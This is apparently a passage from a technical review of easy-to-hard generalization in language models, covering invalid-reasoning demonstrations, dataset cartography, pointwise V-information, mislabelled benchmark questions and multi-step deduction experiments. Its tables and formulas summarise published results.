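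Another version replaced the numbers in the solution but not in the question. In the solution, Leah now has 19 chocolates and her sister has 31, they eat 29, and the answer is 21. The arithmetic is correct, but the reasoning and the answer are wrong for the question. The table gives the accuracies on 800 GSM8K problems.

| Model | Answers only | Valid reasoning | Invalid reasoning, right answer | Numbers from another problem |
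|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | 15.4% | 48.5% | 39.5% | 27.5% |
| text-davinci-003 | 15.2% | 54.5% | 51.5% | 47.2% |
| PaLM | 15.0% | 37.0% | 31.8% | 21.2% |
| Flan-PaLM | 21.8% | 63.8% | 64.4% | 64.6% |

Wang and colleagues describe the results as retaining over 80–90% of the performance of valid examples. Text-davinci-002 scored 39.5%, compared with 48.5% with valid examples, so it kept 81% of the total accuracy but 73% of the gain over prompts that give only answers. The nine points lost are more than Fu and colleagues gained by switching to complex examples. The loss was about the same on problems with few steps and problems with many.

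Performance dropped less for newer and more heavily trained models. It fell three points for text-davinci-003 and not at all for Flan-PaLM, whose instruction tuning had included arithmetic problems with written reasoning. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models had mostly acquired the ability to reason before seeing the examples. The models' solutions support this, since those with correct answers almost always used valid steps even when the examples did not.

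Examples with invalid reasoning also work on harder and more varied tasks. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues, 2023) put three examples with nonsensical steps and correct answers before questions from the 23 tasks of BIG-Bench Hard (BBH). On average, Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code, was about as accurate with these examples as with valid ones, and more accurate than without reasoning. The researchers could afford to test only this model. While writing the examples, they found logical errors in the standard prompts for at least three of the tasks, which apparently nobody had noticed from the scores.

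Deliberately wrong solutions may be useful if the prompt also explains the mistake. In *A Theoretical Understanding of Chain-of-Thought* (2024), prompts that contrast a correct solution with an incorrect one generally worked less well without that explanation.

### Correct easy examples against wrong hard ones

None of these studies compares correct easy examples with wrong hard ones in the prompt. Their results allow a rough estimate for text-davinci-002 on GSM8K, because Fu and colleagues and Wang and colleagues started from the same hand-written examples and both measured 48.1% accuracy with them before any editing. Complex examples raised accuracy by 7.3 points, while invalid reasoning lowered it by 9 and numbers from another problem lowered it by 21. If the damage is proportional to the share of bad examples, and is the same for complex examples as for simple ones, the complex examples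 would keep their lead until about 80% of them had invalid reasoning (7.3 / 9) or about 35% had numbers from another problem (7.3 / 21).

By this estimate, hard examples with occasional errors would still be the better choice on GSM8K. Results on MathQA, whose solutions contain many errors, are consistent with this. Fu and colleagues got 42.5% with complex examples and 34.0% with simple ones, although the simple ones came from the same unreliable source.

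On college questions, by contrast, easy and hard demonstrations gave Llama-2-70b practically the same score on the MMLU subset, so any harm from wrong answers in the hard examples would make the easy ones preferable. That harm may be very small if the results of Min and colleagues on multiple-choice questions carry over to larger models. The main advantage of easy examples would then be that they cost less to label.

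The closest thing to a direct test is a simulation by Hase and colleagues, in which easy data could work better than hard data when hard questions had twice as many wrong labels. They justified this ratio with estimates of expert accuracy, 89.8% on MMLU and at most 72% on GPQA. But they trained linear probes, whose weights are fit to the labels. A model given demonstrations in its prompt can instead rely on what it learned before, so wrong labels may harm it less.

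An experiment with four prompts on college questions would be more informative than these estimates. Two prompts would contain easy examples and two would contain hard ones. In each pair, one prompt would use human labellers' actual answers, including their mistakes. Real mistakes matter because a plausible wrong answer may mislead a model more than a random one.

Examples with correct answers do not always help. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) altered the questions in the examples and adjusted the answers to keep them correct. Accuracy on sentiment, logic and mathematics tasks could fall substantially, especially with smaller models, harder tasks and a larger share of altered examples. The choice between easy and hard examples can therefore depend on other features of the questions, such as how closely they resemble the test questions.

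### Whether examples still help strong models

Recent instruction-tuned models gain little or nothing from worked examples on standard mathematics benchmarks. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested models from families including Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 on GSM8K and MATH. In every prompt, they instructed the model to reason step by step and put its final answer in a box.

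Cheng and colleagues first found a flaw in the scoring. Common evaluation programs take the last number in a GSM8K response as the answer, which is often wrong if the model writes something after its boxed answer. Examples in the prompt fix this by showing the model where to put the number, so they appear to improve its math. When the researchers scored the boxed number instead, zero-shot accuracy rose above the accuracy with examples. Llama-2-70b's very low zero-shot score on GSM8K may have a similar cause.

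With the corrected scoring, Cheng and colleagues compared seven ways of choosing eight examples, including the complexity rule of Fu and colleagues. Most results were equal to or below the zero-shot score. The complexity rule scored higher on GSM8K with four or six examples, but only by about 0.2 points, or three problems out of 1,319. On MATH, nearly all the selections did worse than using no examples.

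Older and weaker models such as Llama-2-7B, Qwen-7B and the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 still improved significantly with examples, even after the corrected scoring removed the advantage of a tidier answer format. The gains that Fu and colleagues measured in 2022 may therefore have been real for the models of the time. Better reasoning probably explains some of Llama-2-70b's gain from easy demonstrations as well, but Cheng and colleagues did not test that model.

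Cheng and colleagues tested whether ordinary examples are too easy for strong models. They used solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, and by Qwen2.5-Max, a stronger model from the same family as the ones they tested. These examples generally did better than the ordinary ones, but beat the zero-shot score only in a few settings, such as Qwen2.5-72B on MATH with six examples. Replacing half of the words in the examples with "XXX" made little difference in most settings.

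Cheng and colleagues infer that strong models tend to ignore the examples, but their own error counts suggest otherwise. Llama-3.1-8B got 183 GSM8K problems wrong without examples and 182 wrong with eight, but only 91 of these were the same problems. Adding the examples therefore changed the outcome on 183 problems, about 14% of the test, and the gains and losses almost cancelled out. Some of these changes may have occurred because any change to a prompt can alter the early wording of a model's answer and lead to a different solution.

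The findings conflict for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. *From Harm to Help* (2025) reports that worked examples lowered the accuracy of five such models, even though the examples were retrieved for their relevance to each problem. Two of the five had been trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, and their prompts contained solutions in the same style. *ReJump* (2025) reports that adding one to three DeepSeek-R1 solutions to the prompt did not consistently improve the accuracy of Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 on 500 MATH problems, though it did affect how often the models checked their work or backtracked.

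By contrast, *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* (2025) reports that worked examples in the prompt helped reasoning models in most settings. On AIME24, a set of competition problems, a single example was usually best, and further examples often lowered accuracy. The largest reported improvement over direct prompting was 467%, for a model with 32 billion parameters, which is possible only if the model solved at most about a fifth of the problems without the example. With a baseline that low, much of the gain may again come from the form of the prompt.

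Examples may also fail because their reasoning is unlike the model's own. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) proposes that demonstrations work best when the model can follow their steps, and that a better solution in an unfamiliar style may help less than a worse one in a familiar style. If so, the best difficulty for an example depends on the model, which would fit Fu and colleagues' finding that complex examples helped 175-billion-parameter models but not Flan-T5.

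Recent models still learn from examples when the prompt leaves the task unclear. In *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026), two Qwen models with 30 and 235 billion parameters had to infer an unstated rule from two, four or eight examples. Accuracy was higher when the examples pointed to a single rule than when they fitted several, and the difference generally grew with the number of examples. GSM8K problems have no unstated rule to infer, so neither easy nor hard examples add much for a model that can already do the arithmetic.

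## Difficulty read from how a model learns each example

A developer can also rate an example's difficulty by tracking the probability that a single model assigns to the correct answer over one training run, whereas IRT requires right and wrong answers from many models. In the best-known experiment with this method, training only on easy examples did clearly worse than training only on hard ones, which seems to conflict with the results of Hase and colleagues.

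### Confidence, variability and correctness

Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a language model with about 355 million parameters, for five or six epochs (passes through the training data). After each epoch *e*, they recorded the probability *p*ₑ that the model gave to each example's label. The mean of these probabilities over all *E* epochs is the confidence, and their standard deviation is the variability:

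$$\mu = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E} p_e \qquad\qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}(p_e-\mu)^2}$$

Correctness is the share of epochs in which the model chose the labelled answer. The three sentences below paraphrase examples from WinoGrande, where the model must choose which of two words fills the blank. The probabilities are made up to illustrate the calculation.

| Sentence | Label | Probability of the label, epochs 1–6 | Confidence | Variability | Correctness |
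|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A man bought roses and not carnations, as he found the ___ prettier. | roses | 0.88, 0.95, 0.97, 0.98, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 6/6 |
| The dog went to Leslie and fled from Lawrence, since ___ was holding soap for its bath. | Lawrence | 0.35, 0.80, 0.25, 0.90, 0.40, 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 3/6 |
| Amy wrote neatly and Cynthia wrote messily, since ___ took little care over written work. | Amy | 0.20, 0.10, 0.06, 0.05, 0.04, 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0/6 |

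Swayamdipta and colleagues call the first kind of example easy to learn, the second ambiguous and the third hard to learn. A data map plots every example by its confidence and variability. In all four datasets they mapped, most examples were easy to learn. The third example sentence is mislabeled, since Cynthia is the careless one. Low confidence can therefore mean that the model predicts the right answer and the label is wrong.

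The ratings are fairly stable but vary somewhat between training runs. When the researchers repeated the WinoGrande run with five random seeds, the correlation between runs averaged at least 0.75 for both confidence and variability. The method also requires a label for every example, so it cannot identify easy questions that nobody has answered yet.

### Training on a third of the data

To find out which examples matter most, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained new copies of RoBERTa-large on a third of each dataset. This was the third with the highest variability (ambiguous), lowest confidence (hard) or highest confidence (easy), or a random third. Besides WinoGrande, they used SNLI and MultiNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and QNLI, where it decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. In the table, the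 first row for each dataset is an in-distribution test, drawn from the same dataset. The second is an out-of-distribution test, which other researchers built separately or designed to mislead models.

| Training data and test | All data | Random third | Ambiguous third | Hard third | Easy third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande, own validation set | 79.7% | 73.3% | 78.7% | 77.9% | 69.4% |
| WinoGrande, Winograd Schema Challenge | 86.0% | 85.6% | 87.6% | 87.2% | 83.9% |
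| SNLI, own test set | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.2% | 91.8% | – |
| SNLI, NLI Diagnostics | 61.8% | 60.4% | 63.5% | 62.0% | – |
| MultiNLI, own validation set | 90.2% | 89.8% | 90.1% | 89.5% | – |
| MultiNLI, NLI Diagnostics | 65.0% | 64.6% | 66.9% | 65.3% | – |
| QNLI, own validation set | 93.7% | 92.7% | 93.8% | 93.3% | – |
| QNLI, Adversarial SQuAD | 81.7% | 78.3% | 83.9% | 83.3% | – |

Training on the ambiguous third gave better results than training on the whole dataset on all four out-of-distribution tests. The advantage is most convincing for QNLI, where the 2.2-point gain amounts to about 117 of 5,324 test questions. On the Winograd Schema Challenge, a small set of similar fill-in questions, the 1.6-point gain amounts to only seven of 424. The SNLI and MultiNLI figures are the best of three runs rather than averages.

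The paper gives results for the easy third only for WinoGrande. On the validation set, the easy third was 8.5 points behind the hard third, or about 108 of 1,268 questions, which is too large a difference to be noise. That set had been filtered to remove questions that simple classifiers could predict, so it contains mostly hard questions. On the Winograd Schema Challenge, the gap was 3.3 points, or 14 questions.

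Training without easy examples can fail completely. When Swayamdipta and colleagues reduced the ambiguous subset of WinoGrande to 17% of the data or less, RoBERTa-large did no better than chance, even after several restarts. Training on random subsets of similar sizes worked until they shrank to 1% of the data. Replacing a tenth of the 17% subset (roughly 700 sentences) with easy examples made training work again, and the model scored higher on the validation set than one trained on a random subset of the same size. Replacing too many examples lowered its accuracy again.

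Later studies with smaller models got different results. In *Evaluating and Crafting Datasets Effective for Deep Learning With Data Maps*, Bishnu and Gondoputro (2022) trained DistilRoBERTa, a compressed version of RoBERTa, on thirds of SNLI. Test accuracy was 88.9% with the ambiguous third, 87.9% with a random third, 82.9% with the easy third and 58.6% with the hard third. They suspect that wrong labels partly explain the low accuracy with the hard third.

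Mandal (2025), in *When is dataset cartography ineffective?*, repeated the experiment with ELECTRA-small, another small language model, on SQuAD, in which a model has to find the answer to a question in a passage. The model gave exactly the right answer to 73.0% of the validation questions after training on the easy third, 73.2% with the ambiguous third, 67.3% with the hard third and 73.7% with a random third. On two sets of questions with misleading sentences added to the passage, none of the easy, ambiguous or hard thirds was consistently better than the random third. Each score comes from a single run, but the easy third's lead over the hard third on the validation questions is large.

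### Wrong labels among the hard examples

To test whether low confidence reveals wrong labels, Swayamdipta and colleagues flipped the labels of 1% of the WinoGrande training examples, choosing ones that had been easy to learn, and retrained RoBERTa-large. Most of the flipped examples moved to lower confidence. A simple classifier that used only the confidence score then separated flipped examples from untouched ones perfectly in a balanced test. A classifier that used variability instead did much worse.

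They then ran this classifier on the original data. It flagged 31 of about 40,000 WinoGrande examples and 15,000 of about 500,000 SNLI examples. Two of the researchers relabelled a sample without seeing the existing labels. In WinoGrande, 67% of the flagged examples were mislabelled or ambiguous to a human reader, compared with 13% of the unflagged ones. The figures for SNLI were 76% and 4%. One SNLI example pairs "Pedestrians walking down the street passing The Temple Bar" with "The pedestrians are outside" and is labelled "contradiction".

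These percentages also imply that the classifier misses most of the bad examples. If 13% of the unflagged WinoGrande examples are mislabelled or ambiguous, the classifier missed about 5,000 bad examples and found about 20. In SNLI, it would have missed about 19,000 and found about 11,000. These estimates are rough because the samples had at most 50 examples per group, but removing only the hardest examples would still leave many bad ones in the dataset.

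The share of hard examples in a dataset can also be a misleading sign of label quality. *Data filtering methods for training language models* (2026) reports that hard-to-learn examples made up 1.3% of one Russian corpus with 49,123 examples and 18.4% of another, TERRa, with only 2,337. Filtering out suspected errors clearly improved results on TERRa, so some of its labels are probably wrong. But a model may also have low confidence on a dataset that small because it has seen too few examples to learn the task.

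Answers from many models are better at separating hard questions from mislabelled ones, because strong models should do better than weak ones on a question that is merely hard and worse on one with a wrong key. Land and Bikel compared several ways of ranking suspicious benchmark questions, using GPT-5.4 to judge which labels were wrong. When they ranked questions by how many of the 114 models disagreed with the key, 73.5% of the top 200 were mislabelled. Counting only the ten strongest models raised this to 91.5%, close to the 95% their IRT method achieved.

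Recent benchmarks for models that read images have the same problem. *MMGist* (2026) reports that 12 models all failed the same 695 of 23,250 questions, and manual checks found defects in 27.8% of those questions. In *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), human checkers rejected the labels of 41% of sampled images that benchmark designers had selected because a model got them wrong.

The effect of wrong labels on the SGR depends on where they are. Errors in the test key lower the scores of both the easy-trained and hard-trained models, while errors in the hard training data lower only the hard-trained score, which shrinks the gap and makes easy supervision look better. A model-based split into easy and hard groups is more vulnerable to this second kind of error than a split by school grade, because it moves mislabelled questions into the hard group.

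### Difficulty measured in bits

Confidence has the drawback that the model is training on the very examples it rates, so it may become confident in a wrong label by memorising it. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2022), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, measured difficulty on held-out examples instead. They fine-tuned one copy of a model in the normal way and a second copy on the labels alone, with an empty text as the input. The pointwise V-information (PVI) of an example with input *x* and label *y* is

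$$\text{PVI}(x \to y) = \log_2 g'[x](y) - \log_2 g[\varnothing](y)$$

where *g*′[*x*](*y*) is the probability of the label according to the model that reads the input, and *g*[∅](*y*) is its probability according to the one that does not. *V* stands for the family of models. Suppose a label has a probability of 1/3 without the input. If reading the input raises it to 0.9, the PVI is 1.43 bits. If reading the input lowers it to 0.01, the PVI is −5.06 bits. The average over a dataset is its V-usable information, which is higher for easier datasets.

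Some of the lowest-scoring examples are again mislabeled. One SNLI example pairs a description of a laughing woman with the sentence "The woman is not laughing" and has the label "entailment". Its PVI for BERT, a predecessor of RoBERTa, is −7.9 bits, so BERT gave the label a probability of roughly 0.1%. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that PVI closely follows the confidence axis of a data map.

PVI can also help explain why an example is easy. When BERT saw only the second sentence of each SNLI pair, it got 0.55 to 0.59 bits of information about the label on average, about half of what it got from both sentences. So giveaway wording in the second sentence makes much of SNLI easy. A model trained only on such examples may learn the giveaways rather than how to compare two sentences.

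Description length, which Hase and colleagues used as their model-based measure, also rates held-out questions. In theory, it is the number of bits needed to send the answers to someone who has the same questions and the same model, when both sides retrain the model as answers arrive. An answer with probability *p* costs −log₂ *p* bits, so a coin flip costs 1 bit and an answer with a probability of 1% costs 6.6. (Excess description length, which describes a whole training set and not a single question, is a different quantity.)

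In practice, Hase and colleagues averaged probabilities instead of adding up bits. They trained four models (Falcon-7b, Mistral-7b, Persimmon-8b and Llama-1-7b) on 5, 20, 80, 340 and 900 questions and recorded the probability each assigned to the correct answer to each held-out question. If one model assigns probabilities of 0.25, 0.30, 0.45, 0.70 and 0.80 to the correct answer at the five sizes, the question's score for that model is 0.50. The question's final rating is the average of its scores across the four models. A question counts as easy if the models can answer it after seeing few examples.

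| Measure | What the researcher records | Rated examples | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence (data maps) | Probability of the label after each epoch | In the training set | 1 |
| PVI | Log-probability of the label with and without the input | Held out | 2 |
| Description length (Hase and colleagues) | Probability of the label after training on 5 to 900 examples | Held out | 20 |

The measures also differ in which model they measure difficulty for. Swayamdipta and colleagues used the same kind of model to rate the examples and to learn from them. Hase and colleagues used small models to rate the questions and a much larger one to answer them, so that the small models could stand in for people who cannot label hard questions. Hase and colleagues did not use this measure for GSM8K because the small models did too badly for their probabilities to be informative.

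### Why easy training data did worse with RoBERTa

Hase and colleagues suggest that models such as Llama-2-70b generalize better from easy data than the models in earlier research because they learned much more during pretraining. A few easy questions may then be enough to bring out knowledge the model already has. RoBERTa-large started with less knowledge and a new, untrained output layer, so it had to learn much of the task from about 13,000 WinoGrande sentences. Easy sentences help little with that, because in training with cross-entropy loss, an example pushes up the score of its label in proportion to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model already gives that label. A sentence with a *p* of 0.96 therefore has almost no further effect.

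The two studies also disagree less than they seem to, because they report success differently. A WinoGrande question has two options, so a model with an untrained output layer gets about 50% right. With that as the baseline, the SGR is (69.4 − 50) / (77.9 − 50) = 70% on the filtered validation set and 91% on the Winograd Schema Challenge. Hase and colleagues describe values in this range as surprisingly strong generalization. The ratio is high partly because the baseline is low, as on GSM8K, and training on easy data still lowers accuracy on the filtered set by 8.5 points.

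Pretraining is unlikely to be the whole explanation. DistilRoBERTa and ELECTRA-small are weaker than RoBERTa-large, yet both did better when trained on the easy third than on the hard third. Wrong labels alone cannot account for DistilRoBERTa's 58.6% either. Even if all 15,000 suspicious SNLI examples were in the hard third, they would make up only 8% of it, and RoBERTa-large reached 91.8% when trained on its own hard third. A hard third may contain too many examples that a weak model cannot learn, which would fit the generalization gap that Liu and colleagues describe.

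A more recent language model can still benefit from hard data. *SalamandraTA at WMT 2026 Terminology Shared Task* (2026) describes a translation system that must use prescribed technical terms. With the same amount of training data, it got 78.7% of the terms right after training on easy examples and 89.9% after training on hard ones. A mixture with one quarter hard examples produced 71% of this gain. Translation differs from answering exam questions, but the result suggests that the difficulty of training data can still matter after extensive pretraining.

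Researchers could separate these explanations by making one data map of ARC or MMLU with a small model and another with a large model, then fine-tuning both models separately on the easiest and hardest thirds of each map. If pretraining is the main cause, the large model should be nearly as accurate after training on the easy third as after training on the hard third, whichever map is used.

### Disputed answers and low-rank fine-tuning

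The type of fine-tuning affects whether a model learns hard examples. Steele (2026), in *Annotation Entropy Predicts Per-Example Learning Dynamics in LoRA Fine-Tuning*, measured how much 100 people disagreed when labelling examples from SNLI and MultiNLI. In six models, including Qwen2.5 with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, examples with more disagreement took longer to learn. With LoRA, which is QLoRA without the compression of the original weights, the loss on the most disputed examples rose during training, while full fine-tuning reduced it.

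The loss rose just as much when Steele trained a model on the full distribution of the 100 answers, so unreliable majority labels do not seem to be the reason. He concludes that the small added matrices cannot fit the clear and the disputed examples at once. If this also happens with exam questions, models would learn less from hard questions with QLoRA than with full fine-tuning, which would raise the SGR. However, disagreement explained at most about 18% of the variation in how quickly models learned the examples, and most science questions have an undisputed answer.

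Data maps can also guide the creation of new training data. *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics* (2026) describes prompting a language model with easy, ambiguous and hard examples, or directly instructing it to write ambiguous ones.

### Explaining difficulty in words

A developer cannot learn from a difficulty score why a question is hard. In *What Makes Something Hard(er)?*, Cui, Debelak and colleagues (2026) used a language model to look for the reasons. They used the Rasch model to estimate the difficulty of GSM8K questions from the answers of 5,000 models, then showed Gemini 3.1 Pro sets of easy and hard questions and asked it what distinguished them. A second model marked which other questions had each proposed property, so the researchers could check whether those questions were harder.

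The table gives some of the results. The values in the last column come from applying the Rasch formula to a model that solves 90% of the questions that lack the property.

| Property of the GSM8K question | Share of questions | Added difficulty (95% interval) | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later steps use intermediate results | 51% | 1.50 (1.04 to 1.96) | 67% |
| The solver has to derive a rate, ratio or percentage | 9% | 2.04 (1.34 to 2.74) | 54% |
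| The solver has to set up an equation | 4% | 1.43 (0.52 to 2.32) | 68% |
| The reference answer contains an error | 1% | 3.70 (3.04 to 4.35) | 18% |

Errors in the answer key are rare but have the largest effect. The shares for GSM8K are all multiples of half a percent, which suggests a test set of about 200 questions, so the last row may be based on only two questions. The properties also overlap, since a question that requires an equation usually has intermediate results too.

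Cui and colleagues also edited questions to test whether the properties cause the difficulty. One GSM8K question asks for the total price of three pairs each of shorts, trousers and shoes, and the harder version adds three shirts. Edits meant to make GSM8K questions harder lowered the average accuracy of 17 small and medium-sized models from 45.0% to 29.8%, and edits meant to make questions easier raised it from 25.6% to 57.8%. Rewording the questions without changing the property would show how much of the change in accuracy comes from rewording alone.

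A question's difficulty for a model can also depend on factors unrelated to the science a pupil needs to know. *BenchMarker* (2026) reports that ARC questions with two or more writing flaws were slightly harder for models than the rest, and that questions that had probably leaked into training data were slightly easier.

Together, the properties that Cui and colleagues found predict 37% of the variation in difficulty among new GSM8K questions and 58% among logic questions from BBH, but only 9% in WinoGrande. WinoGrande is also the clearest case of easy training data doing badly. Because its difficulty is largely unexplained, it is hard to say what RoBERTa-large failed to learn from the easy sentences.

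## Controlled tests with longer reasoning chains

A StrategyQA question that combines four facts takes more reasoning than one that combines two, but it also requires two more facts that the model may not know. If a model supervised with short questions fails the long ones, it may have reasoned badly or lacked a fact. Generated deduction problems avoid this ambiguity. A program writes a list of facts and rules, works out what follows from them, and picks a statement whose shortest proof has as many steps as the researcher wants. This number of steps is the reasoning depth. The prompt contains every fact the model needs, the program computes the answer key, and the problems are newly invented, so they are unlikely to have appeared in the model's training data. However, the language is stilted and the rules are arbitrary.

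### A two-step and a four-step problem

*Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language* (Clark, Tafjord and Richardson, 2020) gives an example with four rules and ten facts about four people. The question is whether Bob is green. One fact is that Bob is big, and two of the rules are that big people are rough and that all rough people are green. Answering takes two steps, first inferring that Bob is rough and then that he is green. The other nine facts and two rules are distractions.

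Suppose the problem also had the rules that green people are cold and that cold people are quiet. Proving that Bob is quiet would then take four steps: rough, green, cold, quiet. Each step requires the same operation, finding a rule that applies to something already known about Bob. A model that has learned this operation should do almost as well with four steps as with two. If a model does much worse with four, there are three likely causes.

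| Cause of failure | Typical sign | Way to check |
|---|---|---|
| Missing facts | The model also fails questions about the single facts | Put the facts in the prompt |
| Errors that build up over steps | Accuracy falls gradually as proofs get longer | Mark each written step |
| A shortcut tied to the training depth | Accuracy collapses just past the training depth | Train the same model on deeper problems |

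### True/false questions past the training depth

Clark and colleagues generated five datasets of 100,000 true/false questions, with maximum reasoning depths of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 5. At depth 0, the answer can be read directly from the prompt. Any statement that does not follow from the facts and rules in the prompt counts as false. They trained a separate copy of RoBERTa-large on each dataset and tested all five copies on the depth-5 dataset.

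| Depth of the test question | Trained at depth 0 | Trained to depth 1 | Trained to depth 2 | Trained to depth 3 | Trained to depth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.9% | 99.0% | 98.8% | 98.5% | 98.4% |
| 2 | 34.3% | 36.8% | 98.8% | 98.8% | 98.4% |
| 3 | 20.4% | 23.1% | 71.1% | 98.5% | 98.8% |
| 4 | 10.2% | 11.4% | 43.4% | 98.8% | 99.2% |
| 5 | 11.2% | 12.3% | 37.2% | 97.6% | 99.8% |

On five-step questions, training to depth 3 gives an SGR of 96%, while training to depth 2 gives −26%, with guessing (50%) as the baseline and the model trained to depth 5 as the hard-trained comparison. This comparison slightly favors hard data because the deepest dataset also contains shallow questions. A moderate difference in the training data can therefore determine whether an experiment finds nearly full easy-to-hard generalization or none.

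Scores far below 50% suggest that a model learned a shortcut. Clark and colleagues explain that the model trained at depth 0 learned to call every statement false unless the prompt contained it, because its training questions required nothing more. Most of the deeper questions are about statements that can be proved true, such as "Bob is green", so this strategy usually gets them wrong. The model trained to depth 2 probably learned, in a similar way, to call statements false when it could not prove them in two steps.

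It is unclear why the third level makes such a difference. Perhaps a single procedure that works for any number of steps is easier to learn than separate tricks for one, two and three. Even the best models did not follow the rules perfectly. When Clark and colleagues deleted a sentence needed to prove a true statement, the model's answer should have changed to false, but it did so only 81% of the time.

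Training to a greater depth also did not help with every kind of problem. On a hand-written set of rules about electrical circuits, accuracy fell from 97.5% for the model trained to depth 1 to 86.0% for depth 3 and 76.7% for depth 5. Most of the errors involved a type of false statement that was rare in the generated training data.

Ordinary wording was a bigger obstacle. Clark and colleagues had crowdworkers rewrite facts and rules in their own words, so "Alan is blue" might become a remark about Alan's mood. On four-step questions, this rewording reduced the accuracy of the model trained to depth 3 from 98.8% to 18.3%. A model also trained on rewritten problems scored 90.1%. Success at greater depths in artificial language is therefore weak evidence about exam questions, whose wording varies much more.

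### Whole proofs and single steps

A model can answer a true/false question correctly without having a proof. In *ProofWriter*, Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2020) therefore trained T5-11B, a Google model with 11 billion parameters, to write the proof as well. One version writes the answer and the whole proof at once. The other writes a single conclusion, such as "Bob is rough", that follows from one rule. A program adds this conclusion to the facts and runs the model again, until nothing new follows. It then assembles the proof of the final statement from these steps. The model has to solve only a one-step problem in each run, even if the complete proof has five steps.

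The table gives the share of questions with a completely correct proof.

| Depth of the test question | Whole proof, trained to depth 3 | Whole proof, trained to depth 5 | One step at a time, trained to depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 93.4% | 95.8% | 90.4% |
| 4 | 69.9% | 93.1% | 88.9% |
| 5 | 27.4% | 89.3% | 87.8% |

The whole-proof version's proof accuracy fell 66 points between depths 3 and 5. The cause was the limited training depth rather than the length of the proofs, since the model wrote 89.3% of five-step proofs correctly when its training data included that depth. When trained only on shallower proofs, it still gave the right true/false answer to 72.9% of the five-step questions, so scoring only the answers would have hidden most of the failure.

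The step-by-step version's score fell slowly, from 95.4% at depth 1 to 87.8% at depth 5. It lost about 2% of the remaining proofs with each extra step, as would happen if it made occasional errors. The comparison is imperfect because this version's training included everything that followed from its training facts, and a few of those conclusions were up to seven steps deep.

This method needs a small, closed set of facts and rules. It derives everything that follows from them before looking for the answer, and each conclusion adds to the text the model has to read. A college physics question has no short list of consequences to derive.

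### Failures of composition in larger calculations

In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) found abrupt failures in other multi-step tasks, including multiplication and logic puzzles about who lives in which house. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems up to a fixed size. The model was almost perfect on new problems within that range, but its accuracy dropped sharply outside it. When trained on fully written-out calculations, it was again nearly perfect on familiar sizes but failed completely on calculations with more steps or more numbers to keep track of. Training for 60 passes through the multiplication data, at a cost of $50,000, did not improve its results on larger problems either.

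Dziri and colleagues compared each intermediate result with the correct one to see where solutions go wrong. To multiply 7 by 49, for example, the model first calculates 7 × 9 = 63, writes down the 3 and carries the 6. It then adds the 6 to 7 × 4 = 28 to get 34, giving 343. Carrying a 5 instead would be a local error. If the model then correctly adds 28 + 5 = 33, the result is a propagation error, because the step is right but its input is wrong. If it writes 34 anyway, the result is a restoration error, because the value is correct but does not follow from the written working.

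Propagation errors were usually more common than local ones, so many wrong values came from earlier mistakes. Restoration errors suggest that the model recalled some results instead of calculating them. When the model multiplied four-digit by two-digit numbers, a size not in the training data, 82.3% of its correct final answers had at least one error in the working.

Dziri and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for why long calculations fail. Let *s*ₙ be the probability that the result is correct after *n* steps, *ε* the chance of an error at each step, and *c* the maximum chance that a wrong result becomes right again at the next step. Then

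$$s_n \le (1-\varepsilon)\,s_{n-1} + c\,(1-s_{n-1}) = (1-\varepsilon-c)\,s_{n-1} + c$$

The first term covers results that were correct and stay correct, and the second covers recoveries. Without recoveries, *s*ₙ is (1 − *ε*)ⁿ. An error rate of 2% per step gives 90% accuracy after 5 steps and 70% after 18. With recoveries, the upper bound levels off at *c* / (*c* + *ε*), which is 50% if the recovery rate *c* equals the error rate *ε*.

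Dziri and colleagues suggest that models of this type may be inherently limited on such tasks. But halving the error rate roughly doubles the number of steps a model can take at the same accuracy, and checking earlier work raises *c*, so their argument doesn't establish a fixed limit. It also doesn't explain the collapse of the fine-tuned GPT-3. A model that is nearly perfect on problems of familiar sizes must have a very low error rate per step, so a slightly larger problem should lower its accuracy by only a few points.

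A shortcut better explains that collapse. When GPT-3 answered a new problem correctly, the partial calculations it needed had appeared in the training data more often than when it answered incorrectly. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that the model was matching pieces of calculations it had seen in training, which would work only for problems similar to those it had trained on.

### Least-to-most prompting

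A prompt can also turn a long problem into a series of short ones. In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022) had the model first list simpler subproblems, then solve them in order, with the earlier answers in the prompt. They gave it demonstrations of both steps.

In one task, the model has to join the last letters of a list of words. The demonstrations use lists of two and three words. For "think, machine, learning", the model already has "ke" from the first two words, so it only has to add the "g" of "learning" to get "keg". In the alternative, chain-of-thought prompting, the demonstrations include written reasoning but work through each list from the beginning. The table gives the accuracy of code-davinci-002 on longer lists.

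| Number of words | Chain-of-thought | Least-to-most |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 84.2% | 94.0% |
| 6 | 69.2% | 88.4% |
| 8 | 50.2% | 83.0% |
| 10 | 39.8% | 76.4% |
| 12 | 31.8% | 74.0% |

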